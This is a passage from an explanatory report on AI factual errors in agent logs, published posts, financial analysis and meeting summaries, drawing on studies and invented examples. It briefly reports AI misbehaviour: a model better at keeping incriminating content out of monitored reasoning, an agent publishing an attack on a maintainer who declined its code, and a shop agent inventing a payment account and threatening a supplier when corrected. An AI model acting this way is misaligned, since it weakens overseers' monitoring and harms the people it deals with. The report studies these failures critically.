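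Another option is to check each step as the agent takes it. Liu and colleagues simulated this by showing three models a finished trajectory one step at a time and stopping when the model reported an error. Average accuracy in finding the responsible step rose from 24.3% to 36.6%, and GPT-5's rose from 32.7% to 42.7%. This method used nearly three times as many input tokens and did not make the models better at detecting whether a trajectory contained an error.

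Checking every step also produces many false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step runs (1 − 0.95^20). It is more practical to save the strictest checks for actions the agent can't undo, such as deleting files, sending messages or making payments.

Developers already train models to be more careful at these points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a policy for when the model must ask the user to confirm a high-risk action. Developers can adjust this policy for their own products. After long tasks, GPT-5.4 was much better than earlier models at undoing its own changes while leaving the user's work alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions,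 in realistic browsing and office settings. If a user does not reply, Astra can continue with sensible assumptions, but OpenAI says it waits for an answer before consequential decisions.

These tests measure whether the agent acts within its authority, not whether its facts are right. The museum authorised the leaflet order, and a manager who sees only "Order 38,000 leaflets?" will probably approve it. A confirmation request that also shows the figure's source gives the manager a chance to notice the wrong year. Too many requests are also a problem, and OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmations as a fault.

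Logging what the agent read makes false reports easier to catch. The software that runs the tools can record every file the agent opened, every page the tools returned and every error. If the agent then describes a chart and the log contains no image, a simple rule can flag the answer. The log can show that the agent never opened the right page, but not whether it understood a page it did open. This remedy also appears to have no published test of how many false reports it would prevent.

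A log of actions doesn't show why the agent took them. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour considerably better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. But the model writes that reasoning, and it may be incomplete. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. The tool software's own record is therefore safer evidence of whether the agent opened the 2024 report.

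## False facts in posts and published text

Readers can't check a published text against the agent's tool log, and the publisher's name gives them a reason to trust what they read.

Suppose an employee of the Harwick Museum asks a chatbot for a 300-word post about the museum's new café. She gives it one sentence from the annual report, in which the director says the café may have helped visitor numbers. The model could write a shorter post or ask for more material, but to reach 300 words it invents an opening date, a popular carrot cake and a remark from a pleased visitor. The employee works in another department and has no reason to doubt these details, so she checks only the tone before posting the draft.

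### Replies to hotel reviews

Training can teach a model to fill such gaps even when nobody asks for more detail. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, wanted a model that could answer TripAdvisor hotel reviews as a manager would. The obvious method is to fine-tune a model on real reviews and managers' replies, but managers know things that the reviews do not mention. In one pair, a guest complains that a motel has no reception office and no staff on site. The manager replies that the motel was fully booked at the time and that other guests had taken all the cheaper rooms, neither of which is in the review.

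Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the manager's reply from the review. To predict this reply well, the model has to give a high probability to "fully booked", although nothing in the review points to it. It can't learn this fact in a way that would help with other hotels, but it can learn that good replies contain facts of this kind, and it then makes them up for hotels it knows nothing about. Researchers suspect this kind of habit when fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increases hallucination.

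Wang and Ge address this by adding the missing facts to the input. GPT-4 reads each manager's reply, y, and lists the facts in it that the review, x, lacks. The model then learns to predict y from x and this list, c. Because facts such as "fully booked" now appear in the input, the model learns to take them from there. After training, the model can work without the list and should write a reply that leaves out such details if it receives only a review. A hotel with good internal records could retrieve the relevant ones and add them.

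Three annotators read replies to 40 negative reviews and listed every objective fact in each reply that neither appeared in the review nor followed from it.

| System | Invented facts per reply |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the added facts | 5.825 |
| Original model with retrieval | 0.283 |
| Fine-tuned with the added facts | 0.067 |

Summed over the three annotators, the lists contained 699 invented facts without the remedy and 8 with it. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 reviews.

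The rate of 5.825 is unusually high for a chatbot, though, and fine-tuning seems to have caused most of it. The retrieval system used the same model, LLaMA2-70B-Chat, without fine-tuning and invented far less. Wang and Ge also chose the longest replies to negative reviews, up to 400 words, as training examples, and long replies probably contain the most outside facts.

The advantage over retrieval is less certain. The retrieval system drew on facts from the same hotel's other replies, so it could state something true that the review did not mention. The annotators had a search tool, but they may still have counted some of these true statements as invented.

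Removing the invented details did not make the replies less popular. On 200 negative reviews, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's reply in 71.8% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 7.2%. However, they judged how well each reply dealt with the complaint, not whether it was true. Both models are old, but the mechanism should affect any system trained on texts whose writers knew more than the input shows, such as support emails or doctors' letters.

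### News answers from AI assistants

The largest study of false facts in AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion ("editorialization") and context.

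| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All answers | 45% | 31% |

The most widely quoted result, 45%, can include answers with correct facts but no usable links, so it does not measure how many answers contained a false fact. The closest figure is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems. That rate varied little between assistants, from 18% to 22%, and Gemini's poor overall result came mainly from its sourcing.

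Two features of the design may have raised the rates. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which is harder than citing any good source. The judges also worked for the broadcasters, which have an interest in the outcome because they compete with AI assistants for readers. Still, many of the errors don't depend on the judges' opinions. When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and said in the same answer that he had died on 21 April.

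Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three false quotations, two of them under the heading "Key Quotes". It had apparently invented one from the city council and one from the union. The third reworded a real statement, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Checking for exact matches in the cited articles would have caught all three.

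The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It found that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its news questions in August 2024 and 0% a year later, after they had gained web search. Search enabled the chatbots to answer every question, including those on which the evidence was poor.

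Accuracy improved between the BBC's two rounds, about six months apart. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the methods differed slightly. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

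No repeat of the full study seems to have appeared in 2026. When the study launched, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results. It also cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

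A newer project by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that the obvious errors have become less common. The charity asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the models sometimes presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule for one UK nation as though it applied to all four. The questions differed from the broadcasters', so comparing the results can't show how much the models improved.

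### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

False facts are more serious when an organisation publishes them under its own name. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system used to enforce welfare rules. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it on its website.

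Letters that the department, DEWR, later released under freedom-of-information law show the report's errors. It cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on a related subject. Another reference gave the right journal, year and issue for an article by Terry Carney but the wrong title. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) also lists a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

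Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors by reading the footnotes and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). A journalist then asked the department about the missing works, and the department asked Deloitte. In early September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department, which had approved AI only for analysing computer code, complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause.

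"Completing" a citation is the same error as the café post on a smaller scale. A footnote needs a title, a publisher and page numbers, and a model without the source can make up all three. A library catalogue would have shown that the books attributed to Crawford did not exist. The other complaint about the Carney article was that Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation although it argued against excessive conditions on welfare, which a catalogue search could not have settled.

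The revised report removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or about 22% of a contract worth roughly A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings. If so, the findings never depended on the nonexistent works, and citing them only made the findings look better supported.

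KPMG, another large consulting firm, soon had similar trouble. In June, Moon (2026) reported in *A report on the benefits of AI* that an investigation had found numerous AI hallucinations in the firm's 2025 paper on the benefits of AI.

### Ars Technica's invented quotations

The technology news site Ars Technica published AI-fabricated quotes despite its written policy on AI tools and long experience of reporting on their faults. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the story began when an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it. The agent then apparently published a post attacking him.

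Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February 2026, with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. In a passage reproduced by Techdirt, Shambaugh wrote that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". He also noted that the site had not contacted him. Ars Technica retracted the article two days after publication, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site later dismissed the reporter.

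In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter says he was ill with a fever and used an experimental tool to extract word-for-word passages from his sources. That task doesn't require generating text, and anyone could have checked the result by searching the blog for the quoted words.

In the Deloitte and Ars Technica cases, the people who noticed the errors had special knowledge. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Rudge knew the legal literature. A real person named in an invented quotation or book reference can also deny it, but readers have little reason to question a wrong visitor figure that names nobody. The known cases therefore don't reliably show how common false facts are in published text, and they probably exaggerate the share that involves quotations and references.

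### When a published error becomes a source

A false statement can do further harm after publication because search engines index it. Suppose the museum's post gives the café's opening date as 3 May, a date the model invented. A local blog copies it, and an events site copies the blog. A year later, someone asks an assistant when the café opened. The assistant finds three pages that agree and reports the date with three citations. Each citation is real and supports the claim, so a verifier would approve the answer, even though the three seemingly independent pages all got the date from the model.

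A small calculation shows how copying can multiply errors. Suppose the writer of each new page introduces an error with probability e. Otherwise, the writer copies the fact from a randomly chosen existing page with probability c, or takes it from the original record. If nobody corrects old pages, the share of false pages, f, eventually settles where

f = e + (1 − e) × c × f

which gives f = e / (1 − (1 − e)c). The table uses an invented error rate of 2%.

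| Share of writers who copy from other pages | False pages in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 9.3% |
| 95% | 29% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, so the false share rises only because fewer of them go back to the record. Real searches rank pages rather than pick them at random, and a good ranking could keep the false share much lower by favouring the museum's own records. That would not help in this example, because the museum itself published the wrong date.

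The broadcasters' study contains a probable case of this kind, though the original mistake was human. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who checked the answer thought ChatGPT had turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

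Publishing a correction does not always stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. Retracted text can also remain online. Ars Technica removed its article, but Shambaugh's own account links to an archived copy that still contains the invented quotations. Deloitte's false references stayed on a government website for about three months. During that time, a checker that searched the web for one of the titles could have found it in an official report and accepted it.

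These examples show that errors written by AI can come back as evidence in later answers, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often this happens. A researcher could start with falsehoods of known origin, such as Deloitte's two non-existent books, and ask assistants about them at intervals. It would be harder to tell whether a model had retrieved a false title or invented the same plausible title on its own.

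### Unintended errors and deliberate disinformation

Unlike the errors at Deloitte and Ars Technica, disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose, often through many sites and accounts at once. A model that repeats it may be faithful to its sources, in which case it makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, and readers see no difference between this and an accidental error.

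Current chatbots resist some of this material well. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. In NPR's report, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) writes that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot caught the false premise (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

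Other tests are less reassuring, finding that chatbots cite Russian propaganda from sanctioned outlets. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported this in July, and in September its *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. These results are compatible with NPR's, because a chatbot may recognise a famous false story when a question repeats it and still cite a state outlet when asked about something less well known.

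Intent matters mainly for the choice of remedy. A developer can block many false stories with one rule that excludes sanctioned outlets from a search or gives known propaganda sites less weight. Such a rule doesn't catch honest mistakes on trusted sites. A filter that favours reliable publishers would have ranked an Australian government website and Ars Technica highly, including the pages with the non-existent books and the invented quotations.

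## False facts in financial decisions

Annual company accounts are among the most reliable documents an agent can retrieve, because auditors check them and publishing false ones is punishable by law. The greater risk is that the agent takes the wrong number from a correct document or misunderstands what a number means.

### Why wrong figures look right

An annual report gives the same item many times. This year's profit appears next to last year's, then again by quarter and by division, and next year's report repeats it for comparison. If the company later finds a mistake, it restates the figure, and both versions stay on file. The documents are also long, with the filings in the public part of FinanceBench, a 2023 set of financial questions, averaging 143 pages according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

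When a retrieval system splits a long table into passages, the later rows lose the header, which usually gives the years and the unit, such as "in thousands of dollars". A passage that reads "Net profit 60,000 45,000" doesn't show which year is which, or whether the first profit was $60,000 or $60 million. Repeating the header in every passage would fix this, provided the software recognises the table.

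Readers can miss a wrong number more easily than an odd word, because 66,000 looks as natural as 60,000. Models also struggle to find the right place in a filing. *FinAgentBench* (2025) found them good at choosing the right type of document but much weaker at finding the relevant passage in it.

### One ratio, two mistakes

Suppose an investor asks an agent for the price-earnings ratio of Corvane Foods, an invented company, based on its 2025 results. The ratio is the company's market value divided by its annual profit. Corvane has a market value of $900 million and made a profit of $60 million in 2025 and $45 million in 2024. The agent opens the 2024 filing by mistake, finds a profit of 45,000 and reads it as millions of dollars, although Corvane's filings give profits in thousands.

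| Profit the agent uses | Mistake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | None | 15 |
| $45 million | Wrong year | 20 |
| $60,000 million | Wrong unit | 0.015 |
| $45,000 million | Both | 0.02 |

With both mistakes, the ratio is 750 times too low. An experienced investor would see at once that nobody can buy a company for 2% of one year's profit. But an agent searching thousands of companies for cheap shares will put Corvane at the top of its list, because unit errors produce the most extreme values.

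If only the year is wrong, the error is harder to spot because a ratio of 20 is quite ordinary. It still makes the shares look a third more expensive than they are.

Fixed rules can catch some of this:

- A period match compares the date attached to a figure with the year in the question. It would reject the 2024 profit.
- A unit check reads the scale from the table header and converts every amount to dollars. It would turn 45,000 into $45 million.
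- Recalculation in code repeats the division. It would catch neither mistake, because 900 divided by 45,000 really is 0.02. It helps only if the model got the arithmetic wrong, or if the code fetches the inputs again from the right filing.

US companies tag the figures in their filings in XBRL, a machine-readable format that records each figure's period and unit. Code can therefore apply the first two rules without relying on a model to read the table. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a research prototype that answers questions about filings, computes every number in Python. It then checks that the numbers in the answer match those in its computed notes and that the cited sources exist in its records. Its agents are not yet fully connected to XBRL data, and a ratio of 0.02 would probably pass both checks, since the notes would contain it too.

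The three rules don't catch restatements. If Corvane later cuts its 2025 profit to $50 million, the ratio should be 18, but the original filing still has the right year and unit. The agent needs another rule, to use the latest filing that covers the period. Unit errors can also cancel out. If the agent divides profit by sales and reads both as a thousand times too large, the ratio is still correct.

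### Tests on company filings

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when FinanceBench appeared, GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval gave a wrong answer or refused to answer on 81% of the questions. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) states that recent models have largely saturated tests of this type, which ask for a single figure or a simple calculation.

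Models can still make many errors on a test that is considered saturated. Vals AI retired *CorpFin*, its test on long credit agreements, as saturated in August 2026, when the top score was 73.2%, from Claude Opus 5. Faults in the questions or answer key may account for some of the remaining 27%, but a lender couldn't assume that.

Newer tests give an agent search tools and assign it the work of a junior analyst. The table shows the best scores on successive versions of one such test. The versions differ in difficulty, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

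| Version | Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| Finance Agent v1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
| Finance Agent v2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% |
| Finance Agent v2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% |

The first row comes from *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025), the second from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, and the last from LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, which tracks the leaderboard. The October score predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

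In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, scores in June passed 70% on summaries and on extracting reported figures, but reached at most 23% on building financial models and on analysing the prices paid in past takeovers. The last two tasks combine many figures, so one wrong input makes the result wrong. When every part of an answer had to be right, no model reached 46%.

These scores measure something broader than hallucination. In one published example, an agent had to say whether the health insurer Centene owed rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The agent answered that the company as a whole owed no rebates but some of its local plans did, and it cited a news report on rebates in Missouri. The agent may well have been right, but it lost marks because the answer key required a plain "no" for both years.

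The grading also encourages guessing, a problem Kalai and colleagues criticised in other benchmarks, because a wrong key fact scores zero and an abstention presumably does too. This is especially harmful in finance, where a wrong valuation usually costs more than a missing one.

Better retrieval helps some models a lot. Zhang and colleagues wrote 220 research requests with 11,543 criteria for a good answer, and scored each system by the average share of criteria it met. They ran three models first with ordinary web search and then with tools that included a calculator, market prices and a search of US company filings.

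| Model | Web search only | Finance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the general models with the finance tools, at 49.2%. A system from Samaya AI, where Zhang and colleagues work, scored 56.0%. An unmet criterion is often an omission, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that 55% of the statements were false. Both setups could search the web, so the comparison shows the value of better sources and tools over ordinary search, but not how the models would do from memory.

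The records of these runs do contain one clear type of hallucination, invented web addresses. In about 27% of its attempts to open a web page, Fable 5 went to a site that had not come up in its searches. These attempts failed more often than those based on search results, partly because the model had invented some of the addresses. An invented address usually returns an error, so it wastes time but is easy to detect.

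Questions that span several documents are harder still. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tested 17 models on US filings, both with the correct text supplied and with retrieval. Compared with questions about a single filing, accuracy fell by 18.6% on questions about one company over several years and by 14.35% on questions comparing companies. Mixing up years could explain the first drop, but so could harder reasoning.

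### Consumers' money questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about money want to know about tax, pensions or savings, where the rules change often and differ between countries.

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. One contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full amount, which could have put a saver £5,000 over the legal limit. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, according to Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*

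When the researchers asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. The links were real, so this was bad advice rather than a hallucination. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so they don't show how many answers were false.

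A 2026 test by Which? covered only personal finance, with 15 questions and the free versions of five tools. Its experts gave marks for accuracy that averaged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The errors had several causes:

- Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist.
- Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates of capital gains tax that had ended in October 2024.
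- ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed.
- ChatGPT and Gemini answered a question about travel insurance with a rule that doesn't fit the UK market. The question had not mentioned the UK.

Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, but the examples are still useful because they need different remedies. Retrieving a current official page should correct the outdated tax rate, and asking where the user lives should correct the insurance answer.

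Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, ran a much larger study. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average, and 88% of the time on hard questions with interacting tax rules. Claude Opus 5 did best, with a pass rate of 61%. Free models failed 63% of the time, and paid ones 49%.

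The 57% failure rate includes answers that were true but incomplete, because an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass. Incomplete answers and missing figures or deadlines made up at least 55% of the failures. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3%, or about 1.3% of all answers. Randall gives no breakdown of the remaining 36% of failures, which probably include other false statements. The share of answers with a false fact is therefore likely to be well above 3.5% and well below 57%. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable.

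The strict standard may explain why the study found only 54% of answers acceptable even on easy questions, while experts interviewed for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) thought that chatbots can get the fundamentals right. An omission, such as a missing tax deadline, can still be costly, but a verifier that checks each sentence won't find it.

### An agent that ran a shop

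Chatbots leave the final decision to a person, but in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the decisions itself. In early 2025, under the name Claudius, it ran a small shop at a loss in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers over the messaging service Slack.

Some of Claudius's failures were hallucinations. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, the partner company, but no such person existed there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address.

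Most of the reported financial failures did not come from false facts. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for one. A rough test is to correct every false belief the agent held and ask whether the decision would then make sense. Claudius knew what the customer was offering and still passed up about $85 of profit.

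The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, after quoting prices without doing any research. This is a borderline case of hallucination, because setting a price is a judgement, but quoting one without looking up the cost is close to filling in a missing fact.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes, but it also changed the model, tools and instructions, so the effect of each change is unknown. Anthropic also added software that creates payment links, so that Claudius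 could collect money before ordering. The links should also help with the invented account, because the model no longer has to write out where to pay.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It ran on the same model as the first and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. A reviewer that shares the first agent's weaknesses is a poor check on both its judgement and its facts.

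Claudius also remained easy to mislead. One employee persuaded it, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the new chief executive. Both agents were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic had given Claudius no way to pay for purchases itself, so a person always had to approve them, which limits the loss from a false fact, whatever its source.

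### Who pays for a false answer

The best-known case of a customer losing money through a chatbot involves Air Canada's bereavement fares. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. HalluHard would count this mismatch as a content-grounding failure.

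In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that it could not be responsible for information from a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid for flights and the C$979.48 they should have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

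Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the false answer could have come from an outdated script. The case is therefore weak evidence about hallucination. This doesn't affect the tribunal's reasoning on liability, because it treated the chatbot like any other page on the airline's website. As a small-claims ruling, the decision does not bind other courts.

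US financial regulators similarly apply existing duties to the new tools. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, published its latest annual report on 9 December 2025. The report's chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, warns that false statements about rules, clients or markets can affect decisions, and that FINRA's rules on supervision and communications apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check outputs regularly. *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, says that FINRA's annual report had not discussed AI agents before. FINRA's concerns include agents that exceed their authority and chains of steps that nobody can trace afterwards.

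FINRA's report lists formal governance and human review of what customers see as measures firms "may want to consider". Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, overstates this by describing them as requirements. Only the older duty to supervise is binding. Chen adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks firms about their AI capabilities during examinations.

None of this protects someone who asks a general chatbot for advice and follows it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the Mills Review, which discussed whether consumers could claim compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice. According to Which?, they can't yet do so, which generally leaves the user to bear the loss. OpenAI responded to the same test by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for a licensed adviser.

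### Documented and feared losses

The sums in news reports about AI and money rest on very different evidence.

| Case | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's wrong fare rule | C$650.88 | A tribunal's finding |
| US adults who followed a chatbot's financial advice | More than $100 each, for 19% of those surveyed | Their own accounts |
| Wrong pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 | £17,500 | A possible tax charge in a test |
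| Overcautious AI portfolios | Up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years | A projection |

PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports the survey, which the professional services platform Pearl.com conducted with 2,000 people in 2025. The survey doesn't establish that the advice was false, because sound advice can also lose money when markets fall. The pension error comes from Saturn's study, as Chen describes it. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) mentions possible costs of "tens of thousands of pounds", but the study used test questions, so no client lost this money.

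The largest figure has little to do with hallucination. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. An investor could follow such advice for 20 years without reading a false statement. The advisers' fees would also have cancelled much of their advantage over the models.

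There seems to be no public count of money lost specifically through false AI statements. The confirmed amounts are small, but many losses would be hard to notice. Moffatt had a receipt and a screenshot, but an investor who decides against Corvane because an agent wrongly gave its ratio as 20 has neither, and will probably never learn of the error.

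## False facts in meeting summaries

AI notetakers record a meeting and, soon after it ends, send everyone a summary with a list of decisions and tasks. This summary is often the only record attendees have, so if the list is wrong, they may have no other document to check it against.

### How a suggestion becomes a decision

Near the end of a staff meeting, the director of the Harwick Museum, Anna Lind, says, "Maybe we could try opening the café on Mondays." Her deputy, Paul Reyes, answers, "I could ask the caterers what that would cost. Let's come back to it on the 14th." The notetaker's summary reads:

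> Decision: the café will open on Mondays from the 14th. Owner: Anna Lind.

Nobody decided anything at the meeting, Reyes was the one who offered to do something, and the 14th is only the date of the next discussion. A check for unfamiliar names and dates would miss the summary's errors because the café, Mondays, the 14th and Lind are all from the meeting.

A notetaker usually works in five stages, and any of them can damage the record.

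| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns sound into words | "The 14th" becomes "the 4th", or a pause becomes a sentence nobody spoke |
| Speaker labelling | Separates the voices and matches them to names | Reyes's offer appears under Lind's name |
| Summarising | Condenses the transcript | "Maybe we could try" becomes "the team agreed" |
| Extracting decisions and tasks | Fills in fields for the task, owner and date | The date of the next discussion becomes the opening date |
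| Sending | Passes the list to people, calendars and other agents | A scheduling agent books café staff for Mondays |

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech-recognition competitions, notes that a language model can compensate for some wrong words and speaker labels in the transcript when it summarises. If Reyes says later that he will ring the caterers tomorrow, the model may work out whose task it is. Extraction tends to add errors instead, because a model given a form with spaces for an owner and a date is likely to fill both, unless the form also has an entry for "nothing agreed".

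### The recording is the only source

A meeting summary must be faithful to the recording, and a web search can't show what Lind said. The café summary would still be wrong even if the museum did later open on Mondays. If Reyes misquotes the café's takings, good minutes should attribute the wrong figure to him and not silently correct it.

An organisation's own files can help with names and technical terms. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Otter.ai, which makes a notetaker, measured how much these files help. They had a language model invent 160 organisations with staff, projects, emails and slides, and turned scripts of the organisations' meetings into 570 hours of synthetic speech. Because they knew the facts behind every meeting, they could score names and figures exactly. They tested two systems on 238 of the meetings, one built on OpenAI's models and one on Google's.

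| Measure | Recording only | Plus the system's notes of past meetings | Plus name lists, voice samples and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right owner for a task, OpenAI | 48.5% | 50.4% | 69.0% |
| Right owner for a task, Google | 6.9% | 7.1% | 63.0% |
| Numbers and dates recovered, OpenAI | 68.0% | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| Numbers and dates recovered, Google | 96.0% | 96.3% | 97.5% |

(The owner scores don't compare the two systems, because the OpenAI system got credit for partly correct names and the Google system did not.)

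The systems' own notes of past meetings made almost no difference, probably because they contained the same kinds of mistake. In one case, the OpenAI system called a task's owner "Bevan" when it had only the recording, and "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes. It got the right name, Devon Ashby, only when it had the full set of files. Even with all the files, about a third of the tasks lacked the right owner.

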